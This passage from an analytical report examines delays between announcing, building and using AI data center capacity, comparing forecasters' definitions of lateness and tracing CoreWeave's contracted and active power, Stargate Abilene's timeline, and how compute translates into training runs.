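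| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 | no threshold; a forecast of total capacity | removed if land clearing has not begun | 14–16 GW opens |
| Oxford Smith School | not stated | not stated | not stated | 35–50% late |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | North American sites in their model | no threshold; changes in their own forecast | speculative projects moved to 2028 or later | forecast changes of about 1% and under 5% |

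### How much the definitions explain

The sources conflict mostly because they treat projects that have not started differently. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus whose developer promised 300 MW in 2026. Satellite images showed no physical progress. A tracker that uses the announced date will count those 300 MW as late, whereas SemiAnalysis would not have expected them in 2026.

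SynMax's figures show how large this effect can be. Developers had at some point announced 2026 openings for nearly 600 projects totaling over 30 GW. SynMax attributes a forecast of 21 GW to SemiAnalysis. If 21 GW opens, about 30% of the announced capacity will have missed the year, even though SemiAnalysis had no need to change its forecast. If 15 GW opens, half will have missed it. A forecast can therefore stay stable while many projects miss their announced dates, because it changes only when delays differ from what the forecaster expected.

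Some unrealistic dates are easy to recognize in advance. SynMax checked its past forecasts for projects whose reported opening date was earlier than the earliest date it considered possible. Of the 2.2 GW in this group, only one 30 MW facility opened on schedule.

The definition of "late" matters less, but it can still change whether a particular site counts as late. If Epoch AI's forecasts had been the official schedules, Colossus 2 and Abilene would both be late under a three-month threshold, though Abilene only barely. Neither would be late under Sightline's rule, because both passed 1 GW in 2026. New Carlisle would be on time by either standard, and Prometheus would be late by both. Under Sightline's rule, a project that slipped from December to January would be late after only one month.

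Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of capacity that came online worldwide in 2025, but SynMax estimated about 11 GW in the United States alone, so Sightline must have missed a lot of capacity or used a narrower definition. This gap supports the complaint by Knuhtsen and colleagues that Sightline's sample leans toward large, publicly announced projects. Their own figure has a different weakness, because it is a total in which early openings at some sites can offset delays at others.

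Funded projects do get delayed. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver a 50 MW building for the cloud company Nebius in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that late equipment and slow installation stretched this to 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery of a campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power to 2029 because the gas pipeline lacked a viable route and faced a longer federal review. Epoch AI, by contrast, projects that the whole campus will be complete in 2028.

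After all these adjustments, SynMax's and SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the United States in 2026 still differ by 5 to 7 GW. SynMax says that land had not been cleared for about 2 GW of the 21 GW, and that several more gigawatts would have to open earlier than its median predictions. The two disagree about building speed, so a better definition of "late" won't close the gap.

### What opened in 2026

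A full count won't be possible until the end of the year, but Epoch AI's site records already give a lower limit. By late November, they listed 1,246 MW of IT power at Colossus 2, up from 239 MW at the end of 2025. The table compares this increase with growth at five other large campuses.

| Campus | IT power at end of 2025 | IT power in late November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 239 MW | 1,246 MW | 1,007 MW |
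| Abilene | 206 MW | 824 MW | 618 MW |
| Prometheus | 76 MW | 676 MW | 600 MW |
| New Carlisle | 626 MW | 1,037 MW | 411 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 0 MW | 369 MW | 369 MW |
| Fayetteville | 321 MW | 636 MW | 315 MW |

The six campuses added about 3.3 GW of IT power, or 4.3 GW of facility power. Part of the increase at Prometheus may belong to 2025, since Epoch AI first judged five of its buildings operational from an image taken on January 18. Even so, the six campuses added nearly as much power as Sightline counted under construction worldwide in February, so that count was almost certainly too low.

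The wider database covers 99 sites with 20.4 GW of facility power, but it can't be used in the same way because Epoch AI added many of the sites during the year, and some of those had opened before 2026.

Chip sales provide a rougher check. If chips are deployed one quarter after sale, the number of H100e running worldwide would have grown from about 16 million to 33 million in the first nine months of 2026. At 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, the additional 17 million would need about 14 GW of IT power. With a lag of two quarters, the additional chips would need about 12 GW. Either figure would be a large amount of new capacity for nine months, though some of the chips may have replaced older ones in existing buildings. The calculation also assumes that the chips were powered on after the usual lag, so it can't rule out that many waited longer.

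This evidence makes a general halt in construction implausible, but it is not enough to choose between 14 GW and 21 GW for the United States. Delays at the best-documented sites mostly lasted a few months, but were much longer where a campus depended on a new gas plant. Leased sites seem to have had delays too, since Microsoft blamed its October cut to spending guidance on late deliveries by outside developers.

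### Whether larger investments take longer

Epoch AI's essay on slowing growth gives a reason to expect longer waits as projects get bigger. Investors don't know what a much larger stock of compute will earn, so they prefer to expand in stages and see the results before paying for more. Larger stages also run into slower constraints. An AI developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but it may need a new building for hundreds of thousands and a new chip factory for tens of millions. Epoch AI estimates the lead time at each scale:

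| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

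The middle of the range for buying chips, on a logarithmic scale, is about $170 million. An investment of $300 billion is about 1,700 times that, or 3.2 tenfold increases. The lead time rises by four years over that span, or about 1.2 years per tenfold increase, which Epoch AI rounds to a year. The slope depends heavily on the chip factory, though, and a developer whose chips come from existing factories doesn't have to wait for a new one.

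The effect on growth also depends on how the delays combine. OpenAI's compute stock, which the essay put at over $15 billion, would reach $1 trillion after 1.8 tenfold increases. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would move the date from 2030 to about 2032. Epoch AI apparently arrives at 2035 by counting the longer waits repeatedly, because each round of investment starts only after the previous one has produced results. Epoch AI also says the effect might be smaller, "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although 8 months is already less than its main estimate of a year.

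Growth has not slowed as the essay predicted. OpenAI plans to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in the previous year, compared with the essay's growth rate of 2.2 times a year. The record for compute at a single site rose from 100,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.475 million at Colossus 2 in late November 2026. It doubled about every seven months, the same pace Epoch AI found in June. Measured by power, the record has doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more work per watt.

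The argument is stronger for future sites. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to pass Colossus 2 until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight campus in Texas would reach 2 million H100e. If the trend continued from the November record, the largest site would have nearly 4 million by then. Plans for two even larger campuses have since shrunk or slipped. Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million. It had projected 3.7 million for Hyperion at the start of 2028, and now projects 2.8 million at the end of that year.

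Longer lead times would produce a pause like this. But Epoch AI's database includes a planned site only once construction has started. A campus begun in early 2027 and built as fast as Colossus 2 could open by mid-2028, and it would not be in the database yet.

Build times give mixed evidence. Colossus 1, an extreme outlier, took 122 days to reach about 100,000 H100e. The same company took about 16 months to reach 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2. That is about one extra year for an elevenfold increase, which matches Epoch AI's rule surprisingly well for a single pair of sites.

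In SynMax's study of 138 US projects due in 2025, large projects finished as quickly as small ones, and the median construction time had fallen by five months. The projects totaled 9 GW, an average of 65 MW each, so these findings may not hold for gigawatt campuses. SynMax's medians also exclude extreme delays and unusually fast projects such as Meta's tent data centers.

The main objection to the lead-time argument, which also appears in the essay, is that construction is phased, so a company can use part of a campus before finishing the rest. At New Carlisle, the first seven buildings opened about 16 months after land clearing began, with 398 MW of IT power. The site reached 1,037 MW in October 2026, 32 months after clearing began. The average wait, weighted by power, was 22 months. Investors could start learning what the compute earned from the first buildings long before the last ones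 opened.

Crews can also work on several buildings at once. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, the same as the first. If each building takes the same time, a developer with enough workers and equipment can build a larger campus without taking proportionally longer.

This has limits. Epoch AI notes that a company may want to test its design on the first buildings before committing to the rest. Buildings can also share a constraint that extra crews cannot remove, such as the wait for power. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years for grid connections in several metropolitan areas, and 3 to 5 years for one component of large transformers. Developers can order equipment early or generate their own power, but they may then have to wait for gas instead, as happened with the tents at Prometheus and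 the campus in New Mexico.

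## Two cases followed from contract to use: CoreWeave and Stargate Abilene

Outsiders can rarely follow the same capacity from a signed contract to chips that generate revenue. They come closest with CoreWeave, which reports its contracts, power, spending and revenue every quarter, and with Stargate Abilene, where several companies and researchers have published dates for the same eight buildings.

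### CoreWeave's power, spending and revenue

CoreWeave has mostly leased its data centers from developers and filled them with Nvidia chips. It reports contracted power, which covers present and future sites, and active power, which covers only the part it has brought online.

Most of the figures below come from CoreWeave itself, including its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its year-end results (CoreWeave, 2026) and its *1Q26 Results* (2026). Capex for the second quarter of 2025 comes from Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Q2 CAPEX Hits Record $2.9B as AI Data Center Buildout Accelerates*, and first-quarter revenue for both years comes from Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Doubles Revenue to $2.1B as AI Cloud Backlog Nears $100B* (2026). The last row uses Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

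| Quarter | Contracted power at end | Active power at end | Capex | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | – | 420 MW | – | $0.98 billion |
| Q2 2025 | about 2.2–2.3 GW | 470 MW | $2.9 billion | $1.21 billion |
| Q3 2025 | 2.9 GW | 590 MW | $1.9 billion | $1.37 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 3.1 GW | 850 MW | – | $1.57 billion |
| Q1 2026 | over 3.5 GW | over 1,000 MW | $6–7 billion (guidance) | $2.08 billion |
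| Q2 2026 | 3.7 GW | 1,500 MW | $9.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Q3 2026 | over 4.6 GW | over 1,700 MW | $14.5 billion | $3.66 billion |

The second-quarter 2025 figures for contracted power and revenue follow by subtraction from other totals.

By the middle of 2025, CoreWeave had contracts for at least 2.2 GW. Fifteen months later it had just over 1.7 GW active, still less than it had contracted by mid-2025. If its sites open roughly in the order it signed them, the wait from contract to power is more than 15 months. The company's own statements fit this. In November 2025 it expected more than 1 GW of unsold contracted capacity to come online largely within 12 to 24 months, and in August 2026 it said that 360 MW it had just contracted in Indonesia would start to open in about 18 months.

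Early in 2026, CoreWeave expected to end the year with about 1.7 GW of power. It raised that target to more than 1.85 GW in August and had passed the original figure by the end of September. In November it kept the power target but raised its revenue forecast from $12.4–13.2 billion to $13–13.3 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Global Data Center Hub attributes the higher forecast to prices and the mix of contracts, since management said prices rose by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Revenue growth in 2026 is therefore a poor measure of how much new compute CoreWeave has brought into use.

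### How a late building appeared in the accounts

On the November 2025 call, chief executive Michael Intrator said an outside developer was behind schedule on a data center. The customer agreed to a later delivery and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

The late building had a large effect on capex because CoreWeave, unusually, leaves construction in progress out of capex until it deploys the equipment. Its capex is therefore close to a measure of assets entering service, which Meta, Amazon and Alphabet do not publish. When the building was late, capex for the quarter fell to $1.9 billion and construction in progress rose by $2.8 billion to $6.9 billion. CoreWeave also cut its 2025 capex guidance from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, according to Longport (2025). The cut mostly meant that CoreWeave would deploy the equipment later, but an analyst who assumed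 the usual cash definition could have concluded that the company was buying 40% less equipment.

CoreWeave paid $10.3 billion in cash for property and equipment in 2025, but the value of these assets on its balance sheet, after depreciation, grew by $18.6 billion. Its accrued liabilities (bills owed but not yet paid) rose from $0.4 billion to $5.8 billion. Some equipment evidently arrived before CoreWeave paid for it. For those assets, the delay from cash payment to working compute could be close to zero or even negative.

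Under CoreWeave's definition, dividing construction in progress by capex gives a rough average wait for equipment on its books. In the second quarter of 2026, the balance averaged $10.75 billion and capex was $9.4 billion, which gives 1.14 quarters, or 3.4 months. Capex had grown by a factor of 3.2 in a year, and the growth correction applied earlier to the hyperscalers lowers the wait to about 3.0 months. The same division for the third quarter of 2025 gives 8.7 months, which overstates the typical wait because the formula assumes a steady flow and the late building had interrupted that flow.

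Three months is only an approximate deployment lag. It excludes the time a server maker spends assembling the equipment before CoreWeave records it. It also includes data centers that CoreWeave has begun to build for itself, which stay in the account much longer than servers.

### Active power without working chips

CoreWeave's active power can overstate its operational compute. The company added more than 300 MW in June 2026 alone. Agrawal, the chief financial officer, said the balance of construction in progress was high because so much power had arrived very late in the quarter, and that CoreWeave would deploy much of the equipment early in the next one. Some of the 1.5 GW counted as active on June 30 therefore had no working chips yet.

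CoreWeave's capex figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its active power lacked deployed equipment at the end of June. The company added nearly 500 MW in the second quarter with $9.4 billion of capex, and about 200 MW in the third with $14.5 billion. That is about $19 billion per gigawatt in one quarter and over $70 billion in the next, most likely because much of the equipment for the second quarter's power entered service in the third. Over both quarters, capex averaged about $34 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $9.4 billion would equip about 275 MW, leaving some 220 MW, or 15% of all active power, without deployed equipment. Rising server prices would explain part of the difference between the quarters and reduce this estimate.

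Revenue suggests something similar for the end of 2025. In the third quarter, CoreWeave's revenue was about $2.6 million per megawatt of average active power. At that rate, its fourth-quarter revenue would correspond to an average of 609 MW, only 19 MW more than it had at the start of the quarter, even though it added 260 MW during the quarter. The new power would therefore have produced revenue for an average of about one week out of thirteen. If revenue per megawatt had fallen by 5%, that average would be nearly three weeks, still well below the six and a half weeks expected if CoreWeave had added power steadily. It is impossible to tell from revenue whether the power arrived late in the quarter or waited for chips.

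### How Epoch AI reconstructs the fleet

CoreWeave disclosed its number of GPUs for the end of 2024, but for each quarter of 2025 it disclosed only its power. Epoch AI uses the earlier disclosure to work out how much power each GPU needs. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them Hoppers, and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For the newer Blackwell models, Epoch AI estimates 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 watts for a B300, including a share of the surrounding equipment.

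Epoch AI then assumes that CoreWeave buys chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China. For each quarter of 2025, it takes Nvidia's sales from somewhat earlier, calculates what share of the power each chip model would use, and divides CoreWeave's added megawatts in those shares. For example, if Nvidia's earlier sales had all been B200s, the 260 MW that CoreWeave added in the fourth quarter would power 125,000 of them.

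The lag determines which quarter's sales Epoch AI uses to estimate the chip mix. It doesn't affect the date on which a megawatt counts as running, which Epoch AI takes from CoreWeave. A megawatt of H100s provides about 680 H100e, and a megawatt of B200s provides about 1,220, so a lag that is too short overstates the fleet's computing capacity by assuming too many newer chips.

Epoch AI shortened the lag over the year, partly on the basis of what CoreWeave had said:

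| Period | What CoreWeave said | What Epoch AI assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 and Q2 2025 | about three months from buying GPUs to earning revenue from them | 1 quarter from Nvidia's sale to deployment |
| Q3 2025 | no figure | 0.8 quarters |
| Q4 2025 | over 50,000 GPUs deployed "within weeks" of getting access to the building | 0.4 quarters, or about five weeks |

CoreWeave's deployment dates give some further support to the assumption for early 2025. The company made its GB200 systems generally available in February 2025, one quarter after Nvidia's first substantial sales of the chips, and deployed GB300 systems in July, one quarter after those went on sale. But these were the first systems at a company that likes to be first with new hardware, so the dates are weak evidence about the average chip.

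The assumption for the end of the year is weaker, because CoreWeave's "within weeks" counts from when it got into the building. The GPUs had probably been idle for some time before that, possibly months, so their deployment lag was probably longer than the weeks that installation may have taken. Epoch AI puts the price of GB200 systems at just under $50,000 per GPU, so 50,000 GPUs would cost nearly $2.5 billion, close to the $2.8 billion by which construction in progress grew while the building was late.

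Epoch AI also argues that CoreWeave would not buy a full quarter's worth of chips in advance, since it would then have to store billions of dollars of idle equipment. This is a sensible argument about what CoreWeave would plan to do, but a late building can leave a company with equipment it never meant to store. CoreWeave had $6.9 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of September 2025 and $11.9 billion in June 2026, though not all of that was chips.

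The model estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs deployed at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 758,000 to 805,000. That interval seems too narrow because the model assumes that all active power is occupied and that CoreWeave buys the same mix of GPUs as everyone else.

Epoch AI adds 79,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had bought for early 2026, for a total of about 520,000. But 497,000 plus 79,000 is 576,000, so the 79,000 is probably in H100e rather than GPUs. By Epoch AI's method, the extra chips would need roughly 70 MW, enough for about 32,000 Blackwell GPUs or 80,000 H100e. If the 79,000 is in H100e, the totals nearly agree, and about 92% of CoreWeave's computing capacity was running at the end of the year. That share follows directly from the assumed five-week lag, so it does not measure how many chips were idle.

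### What the revenue check can test

To check the reconstruction, Epoch AI estimated what the fleet should have earned in 2025. It assumed that Hopper GPUs rented for $2 an hour and Blackwell GPUs for $3, that customers paid for 80% of the hours, and that CoreWeave added chips steadily through each quarter. The estimate was $4.93 billion, with a 90% interval from $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.13 billion.

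The match is good, but it hardly tests the lag. At these rents, a megawatt earns almost the same whichever chips it holds:

| Chip | GPUs per MW | Rent per GPU-hour | Rent per MW-hour at full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 679 | $2 | $1,359 |
| B200 | 481 | $3 | $1,442 |
| B300 | 443 | $3 | $1,329 |

Modeled revenue would be about $4.96 billion if every chip CoreWeave added in 2025 had been a Hopper, $5.06 billion if all had been B200s, and $4.93 billion if all had been B300s. Even these impossible extremes differ by less than 3%, while raising the share of paid hours from 80% to 83% would close the gap with actual revenue. The check supports Epoch AI's reading of CoreWeave's power figures and its rough estimate of rents, but it would have passed just as easily with a lag of one quarter as with a lag of 0.4.

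### Stargate Abilene's timeline

Epoch AI dates the start of Crusoe's construction at Abilene to the second quarter of 2024, and its later record implies June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Construction starts |
| August 2024 | Crusoe applies for a permit for a gas power plant |
| January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate |
| July 31 or September 30, 2025 | The first chips start work; sources differ on the date |
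| September 2025 | The site has about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 250,000 H100e |
| March 2026 | Epoch AI estimates about 510,000 H100e in four buildings |
| September 10, 2026 | Oracle reports that the customer has received six buildings, with 618 MW of IT power |
| November 1, 2026 | Estimated opening of the last two buildings, for a total of 824 MW of IT power |

Epoch AI uses an overhead ratio of 1.4 for the site, so 824 MW of IT power is about 1.15 GW of facility power, nearly all of the planned 1.2 GW. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to be complete in the third quarter, so the last buildings were at least a month late if the November estimate is right.

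OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe to use the adjacent 900 MW site. That 900 MW, 43% of the larger plan, should count as canceled in a tally of OpenAI's announced compute at Abilene, but as a change of customer in a tally of construction.

### How much equipment was installed

The doubts about Abilene concern how many racks are in the buildings and how many of those are running.

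The March 2026 estimate is the most open to question. Epoch AI's April report counted four buildings as operating, including buildings 3 and 4, which its analysts had judged not fully operational on March 24. If those two buildings held no working chips, the site had about 250,000 H100e in March instead of 510,000. Epoch AI's record for May includes about 100,000 newer GPUs at the site, so the disagreement covers around two months, a serious error when measuring a lag that may itself be three months.

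The power figure for March is also inconsistent across Epoch AI's publications. Its methodology for chip ownership gives 590 MW of IT power for the site, but its April report gives 0.6 GW of facility power. The April report must be right, because Epoch AI's site record lists 421 MW of IT power for four buildings, and 421 × 1.4 is 589.

This mistake affects CoreWeave too. To check its model's estimate of 781,000 H100e for CoreWeave's fleet, Epoch AI divided 510,000 H100e by 590 MW and applied the result, 864 H100e per megawatt, to CoreWeave's 850 MW. This gave 734,000 H100e, close to the model's estimate. But Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power, and Abilene had about 1,210 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Applying that figure to all 850 MW would give over a million H100e, which is too many because 360 MW of CoreWeave's power dated from before 2025 and held mostly Hoppers. Counting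 the older 360 MW as Hoppers and applying Abilene's density to the other 490 MW gives about 840,000 H100e. This is still within 8% of the model's estimate, but the original match was closer than it should have been because two errors partly canceled.

Oracle's spending provides a looser test of the number of chips at Abilene. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for the site, or $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI thinks that many chips would cost about $20 billion, including networking, and suggests the rest may cover other equipment or an expansion. The 100,000 GPUs at the site in September 2025 would have cost up to $5 billion, which Oracle could easily afford from the $35 billion of capex it reported for the four quarters to November. They would also have been about half of what Epoch AI estimates Oracle bought from Nvidia in the first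 nine months of the year. So the claimed number of chips is plausible, although Oracle's accounts don't show that they are at Abilene.

The evidence is weakest for the newest buildings. Oracle's September statement covered buildings the customer had received, and a customer can receive a building before every rack in it works. The November date for the last two buildings is an estimate. The 824 MW figure is therefore best read as the power available to the site's chips, and fewer chips may be running than that power could support.

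### The delay from each starting event

| Clock starts with | To the first chips running | To six buildings received | To all eight buildings open (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction start, June 2024 | 16 months | 27 months | 29 months |
| Power plant permit, August 2024 | 13 months | 25 months | 26 months |
| Stargate announcement, January 2025 | 8 months | 20 months | 21 months |

The first column uses Crusoe's date of September 30, 2025. The alternative date of July 31 would shorten each of those figures by two months.

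Because the buildings opened in pairs, an average weighted by power may be more useful than any single column. If buildings 3 and 4 opened in May 2026, the average megawatt at Abilene became available about 24 months after construction started and 16 months after the announcement.

Nobody has published when Nvidia booked the sale of Abilene's chips. Nvidia's first substantial GB200 sales were in late 2024, so at most about 11 months can have passed between the sale of the first chips and their first use. That limit is nearly four times the median delay that Epoch AI assumes for the industry, so it does little to narrow down the actual delay.

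### How typical the two cases are

In both cases, the building and its power took far longer than installing the chips. CoreWeave waited more than 15 months for contracted power and perhaps three months to put equipment into service. Abilene's first building took 16 months. Capacity also arrived in large blocks, such as CoreWeave's 300 MW in June or a pair of buildings at Abilene, so an estimate of the lag at a single date depends heavily on whether a block has just arrived.

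CoreWeave and Abilene are a nonrandom sample of the world's AI compute. Together they had about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which was 6% or 7% of the compute then running worldwide if the lag was one quarter.

CoreWeave has unusually strong reasons to install chips quickly. It borrows at an average of 7.9%, so a $35,000 GPU in storage costs it about $230 a month in interest. It also loses about $1,750 a month in rent, at Epoch AI's price for a Blackwell GPU. Customers have often signed contracts before the chips arrive, and some pay in advance. Nvidia is also an investor. A hyperscaler loses money on idle chips too, but it can pay for them with income from other businesses, and Microsoft has admitted to holding chips that it could not plug in. CoreWeave's lag is therefore probably shorter than the industry average.

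In April 2026, Abilene was the only one of seven Stargate sites in the United States with any operating capacity. Epoch AI expected five of the others, with a combined 8.1 GW, to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, almost four years after the announcement. Weighted by planned power, the average time from announcement to completion for those five sites and Abilene would be about 43 months, twice as long as for Abilene alone. Much of that difference arises because construction at the five sites started later, between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Measured from the start of construction, the five sites would take roughly 33 to 39 months, compared with 29 at Abilene.

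## From operating chips to training runs

At the fictional campus, the first large training run ended five months after the chips became available. This last part of the delay is the hardest to observe because it happens entirely inside the building and most developers keep it secret.

### Starting up a cluster

Technicians test each server before they hand it over, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips to work together. The chips divide the work and exchange results at every step, so a single slow chip or bad cable can hold up all the others. Engineers therefore run the whole network under load and replace weak parts before they start a run that may last months. A copy of a model often fits on one rack or less, so a company can serve users from each rack as soon as it works, before the full cluster is ready for training.

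Parts keep failing after the run starts. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, and attributes most of them to hardware. The run was still productive more than 90% of the time, so the average interruption wasted at most about 18 minutes. If a cluster of 100,000 chips had the same failure rate per chip, and each failure wasted 18 minutes, the run would lose about 40% of its time, so larger clusters need faster recovery.

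A new type of chip also needs new software. Engineers have to rewrite the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, then check that a model still learns as it did on the old chips. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and according to its prospectus, the software that assigns work to them took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Moving from one Nvidia generation to the next is presumably much quicker than adding a new supplier.

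### How much training a cluster can do

The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Take 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, at 35% utilization for 90 days:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 7,776,000 = about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Utilization here means the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic for the model, not the share of hours in which the chip is busy or rented. A chip can be busy all day and reach only 35% of its peak because it spends much of that time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips.

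Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its chips' peak computing speed to train Llama 3. This is unusually good evidence because Meta measured it, while most other figures are assumptions. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues assumed 40% for the largest runs in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for two Chinese developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), partly because the developers' H800 chips have slower memory and connections than H100s. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. These figures are lower because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

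| Utilization | Source | Output of the same cluster in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 38–43% | measured by Meta for Llama 3 | 2.9–3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 40% | assumed by Pilz and colleagues | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 15–35% | assumed by Denain and Wu for ordinary training | 1.2–2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 5–20% | assumed by Denain and Wu for reinforcement learning | 0.4–1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A developer that moves from ordinary training to reinforcement learning could therefore get far fewer FLOP from the same chips. That would not mean the chips had started operating late, or that the resulting model was worse.

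Counts in H100e are based on 8-bit speed and need adjusting before they go into the formula. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so using the 8-bit figure for a 16-bit run would double the answer to 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For a fleet of H100s, multiplying by the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second corrects this.

Mixed fleets need more care because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, chips without 8-bit support enter the count at their 16-bit speed. Such a chip with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second would count as half an H100e, even though it matches a whole H100 in 16-bit training. Adding up the 16-bit speeds of the actual chips is safer.

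Some developers train in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the higher peak is correct. Denain and Wu assume 16-bit unless the developer has stated otherwise, and in their sample only MiniMax-M2's developer had. For that model, they raised the H800's peak from 989 trillion to 1,513 trillion FLOP per second, an increase of about 50%.

### What OpenAI's power figures imply

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has directly disclosed its compute over time in units of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its year-end figures were 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW (an estimate) for 2025. These figures roughly triple each year, but the first two are heavily rounded. If each is right to within 0.05 GW, compute could have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024.

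Epoch AI converts the power into chips much as it does for CoreWeave, using Nvidia's sales mix. Its second method starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The table shows 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Disclosed power | H100e estimated from power | H100e estimated from spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | – |
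| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The spending method needs an extra step because a year's bill pays for the average fleet, and OpenAI had far more chips in December than in January. If spending grew smoothly by a factor of 2.4, the rate at the end of 2025 was about $24 billion a year, or 1.5 times the year's total. Dividing that rate by the 8,760 hours in a year and by 1.64 million H100e gives a rental price of about $1.70 an hour, which is plausible for long contracts.

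The power-based and spending-based estimates for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%, which supports Epoch AI's reading of OpenAI's figures as IT power. If the figures were facility power, the power-based estimate would fall to between 1 million and 1.2 million H100e, around the bottom of the spending-based interval. The agreement also makes it unlikely that OpenAI's fleet was half or twice the size that Epoch AI estimates.

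The close match is probably partly luck, though. A year earlier, the spending-based estimate was 32% higher than the power-based one. The methods therefore disagree about growth in 2025, which was 4.5 times by power and 3.2 times by spending. That gap matters more for a forecast than the 6% difference. Neither method shows how many of the chips were busy, or whether they were training models or serving users. Both probably leave out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as 25%.

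The same comparison works less well for Anthropic. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that much of the power may have arrived late in the year, or that Anthropic's Amazon and Google chips were cheaper. Epoch's estimate of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic rests mainly on OpenAI's guess about its rival, and has a 90% interval from 0.84 million to 1.72 million.

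### Lab figures for 2026

No comparable H100e estimates exist yet for the end of 2026, but spending and contracts give some indication. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of the year. Forlini gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. Anthropic's second-quarter spending alone was about four-fifths of the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent in all of 2025.

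Part of the increase came from chips that were already running. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which had bought xAI. The deal raised Anthropic's compute and lowered that of xAI (now SpaceXAI), but it did not change the world's operational compute. A deal like this can give a lab a large cluster without the usual wait for construction and installation.

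The deal also means that a site's total compute is no longer a good measure of how much its owner can use. Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100e in late November. Google had contracted to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October. If those GPUs are Blackwells, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. If they are also at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI had at most 1.2 million H100e left there, before subtracting Anthropic's share.

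In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. That would roughly triple OpenAI's power again. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, Epoch AI expected computing capacity to grow about fourfold, which would bring OpenAI to around 7 million H100e.

### Experiments, training and serving users

Only a small share of a lab's compute goes into the training runs that produce its released models. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share for 2024 by adding up the rental cost of the final runs for models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Denain and Wu later made similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D spending when they went public.

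| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
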